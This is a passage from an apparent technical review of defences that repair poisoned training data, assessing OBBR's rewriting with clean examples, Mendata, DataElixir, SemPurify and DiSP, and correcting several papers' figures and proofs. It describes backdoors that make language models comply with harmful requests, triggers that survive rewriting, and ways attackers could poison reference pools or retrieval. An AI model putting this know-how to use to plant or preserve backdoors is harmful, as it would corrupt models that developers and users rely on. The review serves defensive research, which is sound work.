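Halloran and Bhatt also define attack success in two ways. Their main text counts responses that comply with the harmful request, and their appendix counts every response that isn't a refusal. Harmless advice in reply to a harmful request therefore counts as a successful attack only in the appendix. A model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe by both definitions. This is a concern if OBBR leaves responses unchanged, because the 400 safe responses are replies to harmful requests, and many are presumably refusals. After rewriting, those refusals would follow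 harmless requests. Halloran and Bhatt did not test whether the resulting models refuse ordinary questions.

All five backdoors are meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Other defences are less effective against this kind. Li and colleagues found that CleanGen cut the success rate of backdoors that trigger a fixed refusal from 84% to 0.1%, but left backdoors that trigger harmful answers at 42%. (They give the undefended rate for harmful answers as 96% beside that result and 84% in their main results. The 96% is probably a copying error, because the five numbers behind it are identical to those for a different task.) But backdoors that trigger harmful answers also suit a rewriter told to look for harm. If a backdoor makes the model praise a company or refuse a harmless question, its poisoned records may contain nothing that looks malicious, and Halloran and Bhatt did not test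 OBBR on such records.

They also don't report how many of the 400 poisoned records still contained a trigger or a harmful request after rewriting. One can't infer this from the attack success rate, because attack success fell by only 5 to 9 points when Li and colleagues used 100 poisoned records instead of 400. The 90% cleaning rate in the running example is therefore still an assumption, and a developer would have to inspect a sample of rewritten records to estimate the actual rate.

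### Results without a trigger

The clean examples made a much bigger difference in the triggerless test. Its 4,900 harmless records came from a dataset of book passages. The table shows how many harmful requests each model complied with, out of the 323 in StrongREJECT, a standard safety benchmark.

| Condition | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.1% | 27.2% | 20.3% |
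| No defence | 57.2% | 72.0% | 70.9% | 76.2% |
| OBBR | 25.9% | 33.4% | 30.7% | 34.5% |
| Closed-book | 54.1% | 49.2% | 64.4% | 71.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 73.3% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| DPR | 35.1% | 57.8% | 43.5% | 41.2% |

On average, OBBR reduced compliance from 69% to 31%, while closed-book rewriting with OBBR's instructions reduced it only to 60%. Halloran and Bhatt credit the clean examples, which is reasonable because little else differs between the two methods. But the examples also affect the 4,900 harmless records. Given a book passage and three UltraFeedback examples, a rewriter may turn the passage into something like a conversation with an assistant. Training on thousands of these could help preserve a model's safety training whether or not rewriting removes the poison. To separate the two effects, one could rewrite only the malicious records or use three random clean examples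 instead of similar ones, but Halloran and Bhatt report neither test.

The smaller Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests fell almost to its level before fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B still complied with a third of them, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. Surviving poison may not explain all of that gap, since Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safety training. Fine-tuning on the 4,900 harmless records alone would have shown how much of the gap came from this effect.

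Some of Halloran and Bhatt's summary figures need correction here too. They report a relative reduction of 55% for OBBR and 23% for closed-book methods. The 55% is right, but the 23% is the average for DPR and Paraphrase only, and including the third method lowers it to about 20%. They also write that closed-book rewriting improved safety by just 6.9% on three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. That figure fits only if Llama-3.1-8B, where the reduction was 32%, is replaced with Qwen-2.5-7B.

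### Why clean examples might help

Halloran and Bhatt also offer two theorems to show that open-book rewriting must be safer than closed-book rewriting. Their reasoning resembles a well-known account of how language models learn from examples in a prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) treats the model as inferring a hidden concept that the examples share. Given several names, each followed by a nationality, the model infers that the task is to supply nationalities and gives one for the next name.

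In the theorems, the hidden concept has only two possible values, benign (*B*) and malicious (*M*). You can think of them as two modes of writing. Let *x* be the record together with the rewriter's instructions, and let *e* be the three clean examples. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each mode after the rewriter has processed the examples is:

P(*B* | *e*, *x*) = P(*e* | *B*) · P(*B* | *x*) / P(*e* | *x*)

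P(*M* | *e*, *x*) = P(*e* | *M*) · P(*M* | *x*) / P(*e* | *x*)

Both lines assume that the examples are independent of *x* once the mode is known. Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(*e* | *x*) and leaves the odds of the benign mode:

P(*B* | *e*, *x*) / P(*M* | *e*, *x*) = L · P(*B* | *x*) / P(*M* | *x*), where L = P(*e* | *B*) / P(*e* | *M*)

L is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the examples are in the benign mode than in the malicious one. Halloran and Bhatt argue that L is above 1 because the examples come from a benign collection. If so, the examples raise the odds of the benign mode, which is the first theorem. With starting odds of 1 to 1 and a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds become 3 to 1, so the probability of the benign mode rises from 50% to 75%. (Their proof also marks the starting odds as above 1. The theorem doesn't need that, and it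 may well be false for a poisoned record. Both modes only need to start with some probability.)

The second theorem goes from the mode to the text. Let *p* be the probability of the benign mode, *g* the chance of a benign output in that mode, and *h* the chance of a benign output in the malicious mode. The overall chance of a benign output is:

P(benign output) = *g* · *p* + *h* · (1 − *p*)

Let *p*₁ be the value of *p* with the examples and *p*₀ its value without them. Subtracting the closed-book chance from the open-book chance gives:

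difference = (*g* − *h*) · (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Suppose outputs are benign 95% of the time in the benign mode and 40% of the time in the malicious mode. Closed-book rewriting then gives a benign output with probability 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5, or 67.5%. Open-book rewriting gives 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25, or 81.25%. The gain of 13.75 points matches the formula, which gives 0.55 × 0.25.

### Problems with the proofs

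The algebra is correct, but the assumption of independence is wrong. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses the same kind of update and states the assumption explicitly, while Halloran and Bhatt leave it implicit. OBBR's examples depend on the record because they are chosen for their similarity to it. For a given record and reference pool, the search always returns the same three examples. Someone who knew this would assign those examples probability 1 in either mode, so L would be exactly 1 and the examples would provide no information about the mode.

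A language model processes the examples as text, without accounting for how the search works, and harmless text may well make a harmless continuation more likely. In that case, L depends on the particular rewriter and examples, and only an experiment can show whether it is above 1.

Clean examples don't guarantee that L is above 1. If a poisoned record asks how to break into a network, its nearest clean neighbours will probably be questions about network security. These questions are harmless, but they could be at least as common in conversations that turn malicious as in benign ones. If L were 0.8, the probability of the benign mode in the worked example would fall from 50% to 44%, and the chance of a benign output would fall from 67.5% to about 64%. L could fall much further if an attacker had also poisoned the examples.

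The three examples may also resemble one another. If each one independently tripled the odds of the benign mode, together they would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability from 50% to 96%. If they were near-duplicates, the first would raise the probability to 75%, and the second and third would add almost nothing.

Experiments on question answering give some reason to worry that safe retrieved text can make a model's answers less safe. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, L. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval, and to 7.9% of those for which all five paragraphs were safe. Safe paragraphs raised the rate in nine of the eleven models. Some answers used harmless information for harmful ends, as when a model turned a passage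 about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Others contained harmful details that were not in the paragraphs, so they must have come from the model's training.

The relevance of the retrieved documents seems to be part of the cause. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports that random documents led to the safest answers in its tests, partly because the models more often declined for lack of information. Safe documents on the question's topic could still bring out harmful content. OBBR deliberately retrieves text on the same topic as the record.

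This evidence doesn't carry over directly, because answering a harmful question differs from rewriting it under instructions to make it safe. One of the two models whose answers did not get worse in An and colleagues' tests was Zephyr, which has had little safety training and gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the questions either way. Halloran and Bhatt's rewriter also rarely refused to begin with, so it had few refusals to lose. OBBR beat closed-book rewriting with the same instructions on all four models in both tests, which is better evidence for it than the theorems are.

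The proofs also assume that the examples affect the output only by changing the probability of the two modes. Under this assumption, any clean examples with the same L would work equally well, however similar they are to the record being rewritten. In practice, similar examples are retrieved to give the rewriter relevant content and phrasing. The theorems leave out this benefit, so they give no reason to search for neighbours instead of using the same three clean examples every time.

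The second theorem also has a smaller gap. It claims that open-book rewriting is strictly safer, which requires *g* to be greater than *h*, but Halloran and Bhatt prove only that *g* is at least as large. The two could be equal if "benign" includes being free of a trigger. Suppose the rewriter copies "Current year: 2024" 90% of the time in either mode because a date looks harmless. The chance of removing the trigger is then 10% in both, so the clean examples make no difference.

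Even when every assumption holds, the theorems only compare two methods, and both may be poor. Suppose a record is so plainly malicious that the benign mode starts with a probability of 1%. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises this to 2.9%, which increases the chance of a benign output from 40.6% to 41.6%. Open-book rewriting is safer, as the theorem implies, but more than half of its outputs for such records are still malicious.

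### Rewriting without clean examples

*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) had already tested rewriting on poisoned training data, although Halloran and Bhatt thought earlier researchers had tried it only against attacks that leave the training data alone. The method translated each record from English into French and back, which was meant to remove any odd trigger phrase. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 35% on a dataset of film reviews and to 13% on one of sentence pairs. Translating only the inputs to the finished model worked less well, leaving the rates at 42% and 23%.

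Back-translation relies on the trigger being unnatural, but a single ordinary word can also work as a trigger. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* found that planting one token per prompt was enough to steer a model. Paraphrasing the text with a language model gave only partial protection, and only in easy cases.

Paraphrasing does worse when the poison is spread through the wording of the whole dataset. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) had a model with a hidden preference for some person, country or religion write short answers to ordinary prompts, then discarded every answer that showed the preference. Models trained on the remaining answers still picked it up. The paper then had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer and compared the result with a control that removed a tenth of the answers at random. Paraphrasing weakened the effect in seven of eight cases, but often not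 by much. GPT-4.1, for example, named Ronald Reagan as a favourite 60% of the time instead of 80%. In the eighth case, GPT-4.1 Mini's rate of naming the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. The paper did not test rewriting with clean examples. There is no obvious reason why that would do much better, because the answers already look clean and the rewriter would have nothing in particular to correct.

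*Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites harmful text on a much larger scale to make models safer in general. It uses Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite harmful web pages so that they explain the dangers of what they describe and every sentence is safe to read on its own. This produced more than 100 billion tokens of new text. Like repair, this approach aims to keep useful information that deletion would lose.

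This method selects text to rewrite differently, though, using a classifier that scores each page for safety. The rewriter then works on the harmful pages. This should help with openly harmful poison, but a planted comment that praises one brand over another, like those Graf and colleagues studied, would probably score as safe and stay in the data unchanged.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same approach and varies when the new text appears in training. It also describes two alternatives to explaining the danger. The first turns the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. The second keeps the wording of other harmful text but inserts a warning tag at random points, so that the model can learn to recognise such text. As a repair, the first is closer to deletion because a refusal preserves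 very little of the page, while the second leaves any poison in the text.

### Cost, quality and new patterns

OBBR rewrites small datasets quickly. On one graphics card, it took 1.13 minutes to rewrite the 800 backdoor records, including about six seconds to index the clean examples. At that rate, the 10,000 pairs in the running example would take around 13 minutes. In Halloran and Bhatt's test on Llama-3.1-8B, the total time for rewriting, training and testing rose from 4.68 minutes without a defence to 6.48 with OBBR, a 38% increase. CROW took 9.15 minutes and CleanGen took 33.67. CleanGen also slows every answer the model gives, whereas OBBR rewrites the data only once.

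The 38% depends on the training schedule. Halloran and Bhatt trained for five passes over the data, so the rewriting time looks small by comparison. A single pass would take about a fifth as long, and OBBR would then roughly double the total time.

OBBR's effect on ordinary ability also looks small. Halloran and Bhatt rewrote LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen instruction-response pairs, and fine-tuned the four models on the original and rewritten versions. Averaged over seven benchmarks, OBBR's effect ranged from no real change to a gain of 1.5 percentage points. Closed-book rewriting did better on the two larger models, with gains of 3.8 and 4.9 points, but slightly worse on the smaller Qwen model. Halloran and Bhatt's conclusion gives the largest of these gains as 8.1 points, but 8.1 is the average relative improvement in per cent. It happens to match the gain in points on one instruction-following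 benchmark.

These results are reassuring about the models, but they are weak evidence of whether the rewritten records kept their specific facts. Six of the seven benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and common sense, which a model learns mostly in pretraining. Fine-tuning on a small dataset changes those scores only slightly, whatever the dataset contains. The scores might have been much the same even if OBBR had removed every specific fact from LIMA. To check the pairs about an uncommon metabolic disorder, a developer would need to test the model on that disorder or have someone compare the old and new versions.

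Quality fell more clearly in other tests. Back-translation reduced accuracy from 95.3% to 87.4% on the film reviews and from 84.3% to 82.1% on the sentence pairs. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a worse result for a type of model that generates text by filling in masked words. Paraphrasing cut the share of outputs that passed a quality test from 82.8% to 66.4%, but the attack still succeeded 94.9% of the time. The paraphrasing seems to have been applied to prompts rather than training records, so this result is only indirect evidence about repair.

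Rewriting can also introduce new patterns into the data. One model following one set of instructions will tend to use the same phrases and sentence lengths throughout, and OBBR's instructions are to write tersely. If the developer rewrites only flagged records, this style will be concentrated wherever the detector raises most of its false alarms. In the running example, that could be 25 of the 40 pairs about the metabolic disorder. A model trained on these pairs might learn to answer questions about the disorder more curtly than other medical questions. This would be an accidental link between a topic and a behavior, similar to a backdoor, and a compromised rewriter could create such a link on purpose.

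Rewriting every record avoids linking the rewriter's style to one subject, but it gives the whole dataset that style. A developer who doesn't want to rewrite everything could rewrite the flagged records along with some trusted records on other subjects. The style would then no longer distinguish the flagged subjects from the rest, but the developer would have altered some records that needed no repair.

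## Regenerating images and image-text records

OBBR gives its rewriter similar clean records to work from, but methods for repairing images usually get their clean information in other ways. Replacing a suspect picture of a frog with the most similar clean one would only duplicate a picture already in the reference pool. Some methods instead use the whole pool as a target, and others rely on a generator trained on clean images. If the record also contains text, the developer can even have the compromised model write new text.

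### Moving images towards a clean set

Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023), in *Mendata*, use the reference pool as a target. They change the pixels of the suspect images until the suspects, taken as a group, have embeddings like those of the pool. The labels stay as they are, so the method only suits clean-label poisoning. It looks for the changes that make this sum as small as possible:

W(suspects, pool) + λ · Σⱼ ‖δⱼ‖²

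Here δⱼ is the change to the pixels of image *j*, the second term is the sum of the squared sizes of all the changes, and λ sets the weight of that sum. W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average movement that would turn one group of embeddings into the other. Suppose each embedding were a single number, with suspects at 1, 2 and 6 and pool images at 1, 2 and 3. The match that needs the least movement shifts the 6 to 3 and leaves the others alone, so the distance is 3/3, or 1. Mendata would have to change the third image to reduce it.

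Calculating W exactly is slow, so Mendata estimates it by training a small network to give suspect embeddings high scores and pool embeddings low ones, with a limit on how quickly the score can change between nearby embeddings. The difference between the two average scores approximates W. Mendata then adjusts the highest-scoring suspects (5% of them at a time on CIFAR-10) to lower their scores, and repeats both steps up to 30 times. At the end it doubles every change. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues set λ to zero and relied on the limit of 30 rounds to keep the changes small, so the second term of the formula did not affect their results.

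The Mendata experiments used CIFAR-10 with 500 of its 50,000 training images poisoned. Using a pool of about 5,000 clean images, Mendata cut a backdoor's success rate from 89.5% to 2.8%. An attack on a single target image succeeded in 17 of 20 trials without Mendata and in none with it. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about half a percentage point, to just over 91%. Training on the pool alone would also have avoided the poison, but the resulting model was only 56% accurate. Random noise that reduced accuracy slightly more than Mendata did left the backdoor working 36% of the time, so the pool contributes something beyond disturbing the pixels.

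That pool was a random sample of the clean images, which a developer could not draw without knowing which images were clean. Huang and colleagues also tried a pool chosen by a version of Deep k-NN, which selected the 500 images in each class that it rated most likely to belong there. With this pool, the backdoor's success rate was 5.0%, but accuracy fell to 86.3%. Both pools had about 5,000 images, so the difference probably comes from which images they contained. Deep k-NN favours typical images, and Mendata then pulls the rest towards them. A clean image of something unusual would lie far from the pool and be among the first to change.

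### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. It can also repair a picture if someone adds noise to it first. Each step of adding noise fades the image slightly and mixes in some random noise, ε:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

Here xₜ is the image after *t* steps, and βₜ is a small number that sets how much noise the step adds.

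Large shapes survive the added noise better than small ones. Averaging over *n* pixels reduces random noise by a factor of √*n*, so the reduction is a factor of 20 for a bird's body covering 400 pixels, but only 3 for a trigger of nine pixels. The diffusion model can therefore still detect the bird when the trigger has disappeared. It fills in the missing parts with what usually appears in such pictures, which usually doesn't include a white square in the corner. But the bird's eye may cover no more pixels than the trigger did, so the model will probably draw an eye that may not match the original.

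*DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) builds a complete repair method around this process. It adds 150 steps of noise to each image and removes them, does this five times, and saves the last ten images from each round. A model trained on the poisoned data then classifies all 50 versions. The model may classify a poisoned bird image labelled "aeroplane" as an aeroplane at first and as a bird once the trigger is gone, whereas its prediction for a clean image should stay the same. DataElixir flags images whose predicted labels change or disagree with the given label. It then looks for a class whose flagged images are unusually numerous or have unusually mixed predictions, because that is probably the class the attacker chose.

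DataElixir repairs only the flagged images in that class. It replaces each one with a version that differs a lot from the original and gives it the label on which the versions agree. If they don't agree, a second classifier, trained on the data repaired so far, helps choose the label.

With 10% of the data poisoned, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time on average on CIFAR-10 and 0.8% on Tiny ImageNet. When Zhou and colleagues trained new models on the repaired datasets, the rates were 1.1% and 0.4%.

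The main CIFAR-10 test favored DataElixir, though, because its diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10 itself. That training data presumably included clean originals of the images being repaired, and a developer who had those could simply train on them. DataElixir still worked reasonably well with diffusion models trained on other data. Over five attacks, accuracy averaged 93.4% with the CIFAR-10 model, 92.7% with one trained on a large collection of general photographs, and 90.2% with one trained on faces. The attack success rate stayed below 1.4% with both the photograph and face models.

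*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack on small datasets that a developer enlarges with generated images. The attack hides a trigger in some of those images while a diffusion model is producing them. DataElixir lowered the attack's success rate only from 98.27% to 78.28% on CIFAR-10-S, from 72.44% to 51.20% on ImageNet-10-S and from 97.56% to 81.50% on CelebA-S. Each dataset started with 100 real images per class.

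DataElixir probably failed for two reasons. It relies on a diffusion model not reproducing the trigger, but here a diffusion model produced the trigger in the first place. The poisoned images also have correct labels, so removing the trigger need not cause the label shift that DataElixir checks for. Xiang and colleagues were presenting an attack and had little reason to tune the defence against it, so more noise or a different detector might have done better. Even so, a backdoor that works at least half the time is a clear failure for a method that had cut the success rates of nine earlier attacks to a few per cent.

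### Guiding the restoration with what the picture shows

The less a generator has to guess, the more detail it should preserve. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, therefore record what an image shows before they damage it. Their method has three stages:

1. An image-tagging model called RAM produces an embedding of the image and a list of tags, such as "church", "clock" and "sky".
2. A simple transformation, such as blurring, breaks up any trigger.
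3. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that draws pictures from text, restores the blurred image. The blurred image supplies the layout, the tags serve as the text, and the embedding supplies finer features.

This works only if the trigger doesn't distort the tags. In one example, a small patch made a poisoned classifier label a church "dog". When the patch was present, RAM added the tags "daylight" and "lead to", but no tag related to dogs. The backdoor was in the classifier, so there was no reason for the patch to affect RAM in the same way.

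SemPurify needs no clean examples from the developer, but it still depends on clean data because it uses RAM and the restoration model, which other people trained on large image collections. The developer has to trust both models.

Yu and colleagues tested it against five backdoors, using classifiers trained on data that was 5% poisoned. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate on test images that contained a trigger, followed by the share of those images that the classifier labelled correctly. GTSRB contains images of traffic signs, and Imagenette contains larger photographs.

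| Dataset | No defence | DataElixir | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% / 10.1% | 1.3% / 68.9% | 1.2% / 85.0% |
| GTSRB | 99.8% / 5.9% | 13.6% / 34.3% | 2.4% / 85.8% |
| Imagenette | 89.9% / 18.8% | 34.4% / 55.7% | 3.2% / 82.6% |

The share of repaired images that the classifier recognises matters as much as the attack success rate. With a patch trigger on traffic signs, DataElixir cut the attack success rate to 2.5%, but the classifier recognised only 41.7% of the signs. The repair had removed the trigger and apparently much of what distinguished one sign from another. With SemPurify, the classifier recognised 92.8% in the same test, but its accuracy on clean signs fell from 98.1% to 90.8% on average over the five backdoors. With DataElixir, clean accuracy was higher, at 94.8%, because it changes only the images it flags.

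SemPurify also worked on other kinds of model. In CLIP, a model that links images with text, it cut a backdoor's success rate from over 98% to 0.2% on one dataset and 3.2% on another. SemPurify takes 0.51 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 15.3 for DataElixir, so 50,000 images would take about seven hours instead of almost nine days.

In all of these tests, Yu and colleagues cleaned images before feeding them to a model that was already poisoned. They didn't repair a training set and train a new model on it, so the results may not carry over to that use. SemPurify doesn't change labels, so a bird labelled "aeroplane" would become a cleaner picture of a bird with the same wrong label. A developer could perhaps use the tags to catch such cases.

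Faint remains of a trigger are also more of a concern in training, because they may be too weak to activate an existing backdoor but still consistent enough for a new model to learn. Zhou and colleagues checked this for DataElixir by repairing triggered test images in the same way and giving them to models trained on repaired data. The attack succeeded 3.1% to 4.5% of the time, which is reassuring for DataElixir, but SemPurify has no equivalent result.

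### Replacing the response and keeping the image

Many models learn from records that combine an image, a question and a response. An attacker can put a trigger in the image and a harmful or useless answer in the response. A developer can repair the response without changing the image.

Wan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, do this without a separate rewriter. Their method, DiSP, is for models that write by filling in masked words and can still respond when part of the image is masked. The developer trains the model on the poisoned data, which gives it the backdoor. DiSP then calculates how strongly the response depends on each visual token, which is the model's representation of a small piece of the image. It masks the most influential tokens and has the compromised model answer the question again. The new answer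 replaces the old response in the record, which keeps the original image and its trigger. Finally, the developer trains the model further on the new records.

The influence of token *i* is:

sᵢ = ½ · Δᵢᵀ Jᵢᵀ F Jᵢ Δᵢ

Δᵢ is the change in embedding when a mask replaces the token. Jᵢ describes how the model's raw scores for each possible word respond to small changes in that embedding, and F weights the score changes by how much they alter the predicted probabilities. The result estimates how much the model's first predictions would change without the token.

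A model with a backdoor tends to be very confident in the planted response from the start, and most of that confidence comes from the tokens that contain the trigger. Masking those tokens makes the model answer from the rest of the image. The choice of tokens matters. When Wan and colleagues masked random tokens, or none, the final model's attack success rate was at least 88%.

The DiSP experiments covered two models and three backdoors, which made the model refuse, insert a fixed phrase, or describe a dog as a boat. DiSP cut the backdoors' success rates from 90–98.5% to 0–1.5%, with almost no loss of general ability. It also worked when the trigger was a faint image spread over the whole picture.

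DiSP seemed to do better than perfect deletion. When Wan and colleagues removed every poisoned record and retrained, the backdoors in one of the models, LLaDA-V, still worked 74.5% to 95% of the time. But the same model never showed the backdoors when trained only on clean data, so the retraining must have started from the compromised model. The comparison shows that triggered images with normal responses are good for removing a backdoor that a model already has, much as Bouger and colleagues found with text. A developer who still has the model from before the poisoning would do just as well with perfect deletion. Wan and colleagues did not train a fresh model on DiSP's repaired records.

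DiSP assumes that the trigger is in the image and the poison shows up in the response. It masks only visual tokens, so it would not help if the trigger were a phrase in the question. It also needs a model that still gives good answers once the trigger is hidden. Before adding the poison in their tests, Wan and colleagues replaced the dataset's original responses with ones written by LLaDA-V, so having a model of this kind rewrite them again could hardly lose much detail. Rewriting would lose more from a dataset of careful descriptions by radiologists, since DiSP replaces every response, including the clean ones. The test datasets were also small (500 to 1,000 records, usually with 20% poisoned), and the training changed only the part of the model that connects images to text.

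### How much of the original to keep

Replacing more of an image can remove more of the poison but can also lose more useful detail. Yu and colleagues' tests of SemPurify with different kinds of guidance show this tradeoff. Tags carry very little information about an image, and an embedding carries much more. The table gives results for triggered Imagenette images, again with the attack success rate first and the share labelled correctly second.

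| Trigger | Tags only | Embedding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.2% / 69.2% | 1.1% / 83.4% | 1.0% / 83.2% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 0.0% / 70.8% | 0.3% / 82.0% | 0.3% / 82.6% |
| Faint cartoon over the whole image | 0.3% / 60.2% | 7.0% / 72.6% | 6.1% / 77.7% |
| Slight warping | 0.4% / 65.4% | 1.8% / 82.7% | 1.6% / 76.9% |

Tags alone gave the lowest attack success rate every time, but also the worst recognition. A list of ordinary words can't carry a trigger, but it also leaves out visual details such as the shape of a particular church tower. Combining both kinds of guidance was usually a good compromise. Warping is the exception, though it is unclear whether the tags did any harm there, because Yu and colleagues' main results give 82.3% instead of 76.9% for what should be the same test.

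A method called BDMAE repaints only the regions it flags as possibly containing a trigger. In most of Yu and colleagues' tests, its images were the most similar to the originals, but attacks still succeeded 26% to 40% of the time on average, depending on the dataset. An image also stays similar to the original when the repair misses the trigger, so similarity alone is a poor measure of success.

DataElixir has the same problem with noise. Zhou and colleagues found that adding too little noise failed to remove triggers, while too much lowered accuracy and caused more false alarms. They lean towards replacing more, so DataElixir picks a version that differs a lot from the original. Choosing this way cut the attack success rate by almost 98% compared with a simpler selection method.

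The labels can also be wrong after repair, because DataElixir has to infer them from the altered images. On Tiny ImageNet, 95% of the labels were correct after repair, but 90% of the records were clean to begin with. DataElixir gave wrong labels to 0.15% of the clean images and left the false label on 2.3% of the poisoned ones, which together account for less than half a percentage point of the errors. If the 95% covers the whole dataset, the other errors must be poisoned images that received a new but wrong label, which would be almost half of the poisoned images.

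The 0.15% of clean images that DataElixir mislabeled are all in one class, because it changes labels only in the class it flags as the attacker's target. That class is one of 200 and contains roughly 0.5% of the clean images, so more than a quarter of its clean images ended up with a wrong label. This barely affects average accuracy, but it matters to anyone who needs that class.

In a test against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, DataElixir replaced the correct labels of 92.8% of the poisoned images with wrong ones. The repair still worked as a defence, since the attack succeeded only 1.9% of the time afterwards.

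How much of an image to keep depends on its use. If a classifier only has to tell birds from aeroplanes, a generator can redraw most of the picture without doing much harm. In a medical scan, the most important detail may be a spot no larger than a trigger. Noise or blurring that removes the trigger would probably remove the spot too, and a generator trained mainly on healthy scans would tend to fill the gap with healthy tissue. The image would then no longer support the diagnosis in its record, so deleting the record would be safer.

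## How poison carries over from similar records

A developer who repairs a suspect record with a similar one assumes that the similar one is clean. This assumption is least safe when the suspect is poisoned, because poisoned records often resemble one another. An attacker who wants a model to link a phrase with a response usually plants many records with that phrase and that kind of response, and these tend to have similar embeddings. Han and colleagues use this similarity in their detector, which looks for records that resemble confirmed poisons. A search for replacements also ranks records by similarity, so it may return other poisoned records from the same attack.

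### Where poisoned matches come from

A developer without a separate reference pool may search the unflagged part of the dataset for similar examples. In the running example, the detector flags 189 of the 10,000 pairs and misses ten poisoned ones, so 99.9% of the remaining 9,811 pairs are clean. But the ten missed pairs contain the same odd phrase and the same kind of response as the 90 poisoned pairs the detector caught, so they could be the closest matches for all 90. If so, a developer who copies the closest match each time will again have 100 poisoned pairs in the dataset and will believe that 90 of them are repaired.

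A separate pool helps only if the attacker could not also reach it. Two datasets with different names may include pages from the same website, work by the same contractor or records from the same older dataset. Han and colleagues mention two large image collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, that an attacker could have poisoned by buying expired web domains. If both collections list images from one of those domains, an attacker who buys it can change the images in both. A developer who repairs one collection with records from the other could then retrieve images poisoned by the same attacker. The developer would not find the overlap in provenance records that give only the name of each dataset.

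Near-duplicates can also get into the pool. Developers often remove exact duplicates, but this misses a text with one character changed or an image saved again at a different quality. Such a copy has almost the same embedding as the original, so the search will probably rank it first.

### The chance of a poisoned match

Suppose 1% of the pool is poisoned and the developer retrieves three neighbours. If these were independent random draws, the chance of at least one poisoned neighbour would be:

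1 − 0.99³ = 0.0297, or 2.97%

At that rate, drawing neighbours at random would give only two or three of the 90 poisoned suspects in the running example a poisoned neighbour. But a nearest-neighbour search returns records that resemble the suspect, and the share of poison among those can be much higher than in the whole pool.

For example, suppose a pool of 5,000 pairs contains 50 poisoned ones, all about office emails, and only 30 clean pairs on that subject. A poisoned suspect about office emails will mostly find matches among those 80 pairs. Even if the search picked three of them at random, the chance of getting only clean ones would be:

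(30/80) · (29/79) · (28/78) = 0.049

The chance of at least one poisoned neighbour is therefore about 95%, or about 86 of the 90 poisoned suspects, even though the pool is 99% clean. If the poisoned pairs also share wording with the suspect, they will outrank the clean ones and the chance will be closer to 100%. A clean suspect about spreadsheets would probably get no poisoned neighbours, so a test on randomly chosen records could make the pool look safe.

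Published image attacks concentrate poison in a similar way. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested attacks on CIFAR-10 that alter images but keep their labels. The poison made up 10% of one class but 1% of the whole dataset. Three images drawn at random from that class would include at least one poisoned image 27% of the time.

An attacker can also target particular searches. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied systems that answer a question about an image by looking up similar pairs of images and text. They planted five pairs for each of 50 questions in a collection of 481,782. Three pairs drawn at random would include one of the five planted for a given question about once in 32,000 tries, but the planted pairs took 97% of the top three places in the search results in one version of the attack and all of them in the other.

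Retrieving more matches dilutes the poison only when the number retrieved exceeds the number planted. With five planted pairs and more than five matches, one version of the attack became much less effective, while the other still succeeded over 80% of the time. With ten planted pairs, both versions succeeded nearly 100% of the time at every setting Liu and colleagues tried. Rewording the question also helped little, lowering the planted pairs' share of the top three places from 97% to 79% in one test and making no difference in the other three.

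These experiments tested question answering, and repair might be easier or harder to attack. An attacker who targets a question-answering system has to predict what users will ask. In repair, the suspect record is the search query, and the attacker may have written it, which helps if they can also add records to the pool. But a developer can freeze the pool and inspect it before the search, which is harder with a system that keeps adding documents.

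Halloran and Bhatt split the texts in their pool into overlapping chunks before searching it. A single long poisoned record could therefore supply all three of the "clean" examples the rewriter receives, unless the software limits each record to one chunk.

### What poisoned examples do to a rewrite

If the developer copies a poisoned match, the poison goes back into the dataset. With open-book rewriting, the effect is less certain because the rewriter might ignore the poisoned example. Halloran and Bhatt define their pool as benign and did not test a poisoned one, but the formulas behind their theorems give a rough idea of the effect.

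Those formulas use a likelihood ratio, L, which is above 1 when the examples favour benign writing. In the earlier worked example, the benign and malicious modes began with equal odds, and the chance of a benign output was 95% in the benign mode and 40% in the malicious one. Now suppose poisoned examples make L equal to 0.5. The odds of the benign mode fall to 1 to 2, so its probability is one third, and the chance of a benign output is:

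0.95 · (1/3) + 0.40 · (2/3) = 0.583, or 58.3%

Closed-book rewriting gave 67.5%, so in this case the rewriter would do better with no examples. One poisoned example out of three could be enough to cause this. If three clean examples together triple the odds, each multiplies them by about 1.44. Two clean examples and one poisoned example that multiplies the odds by 0.24 then give an L of 0.5.

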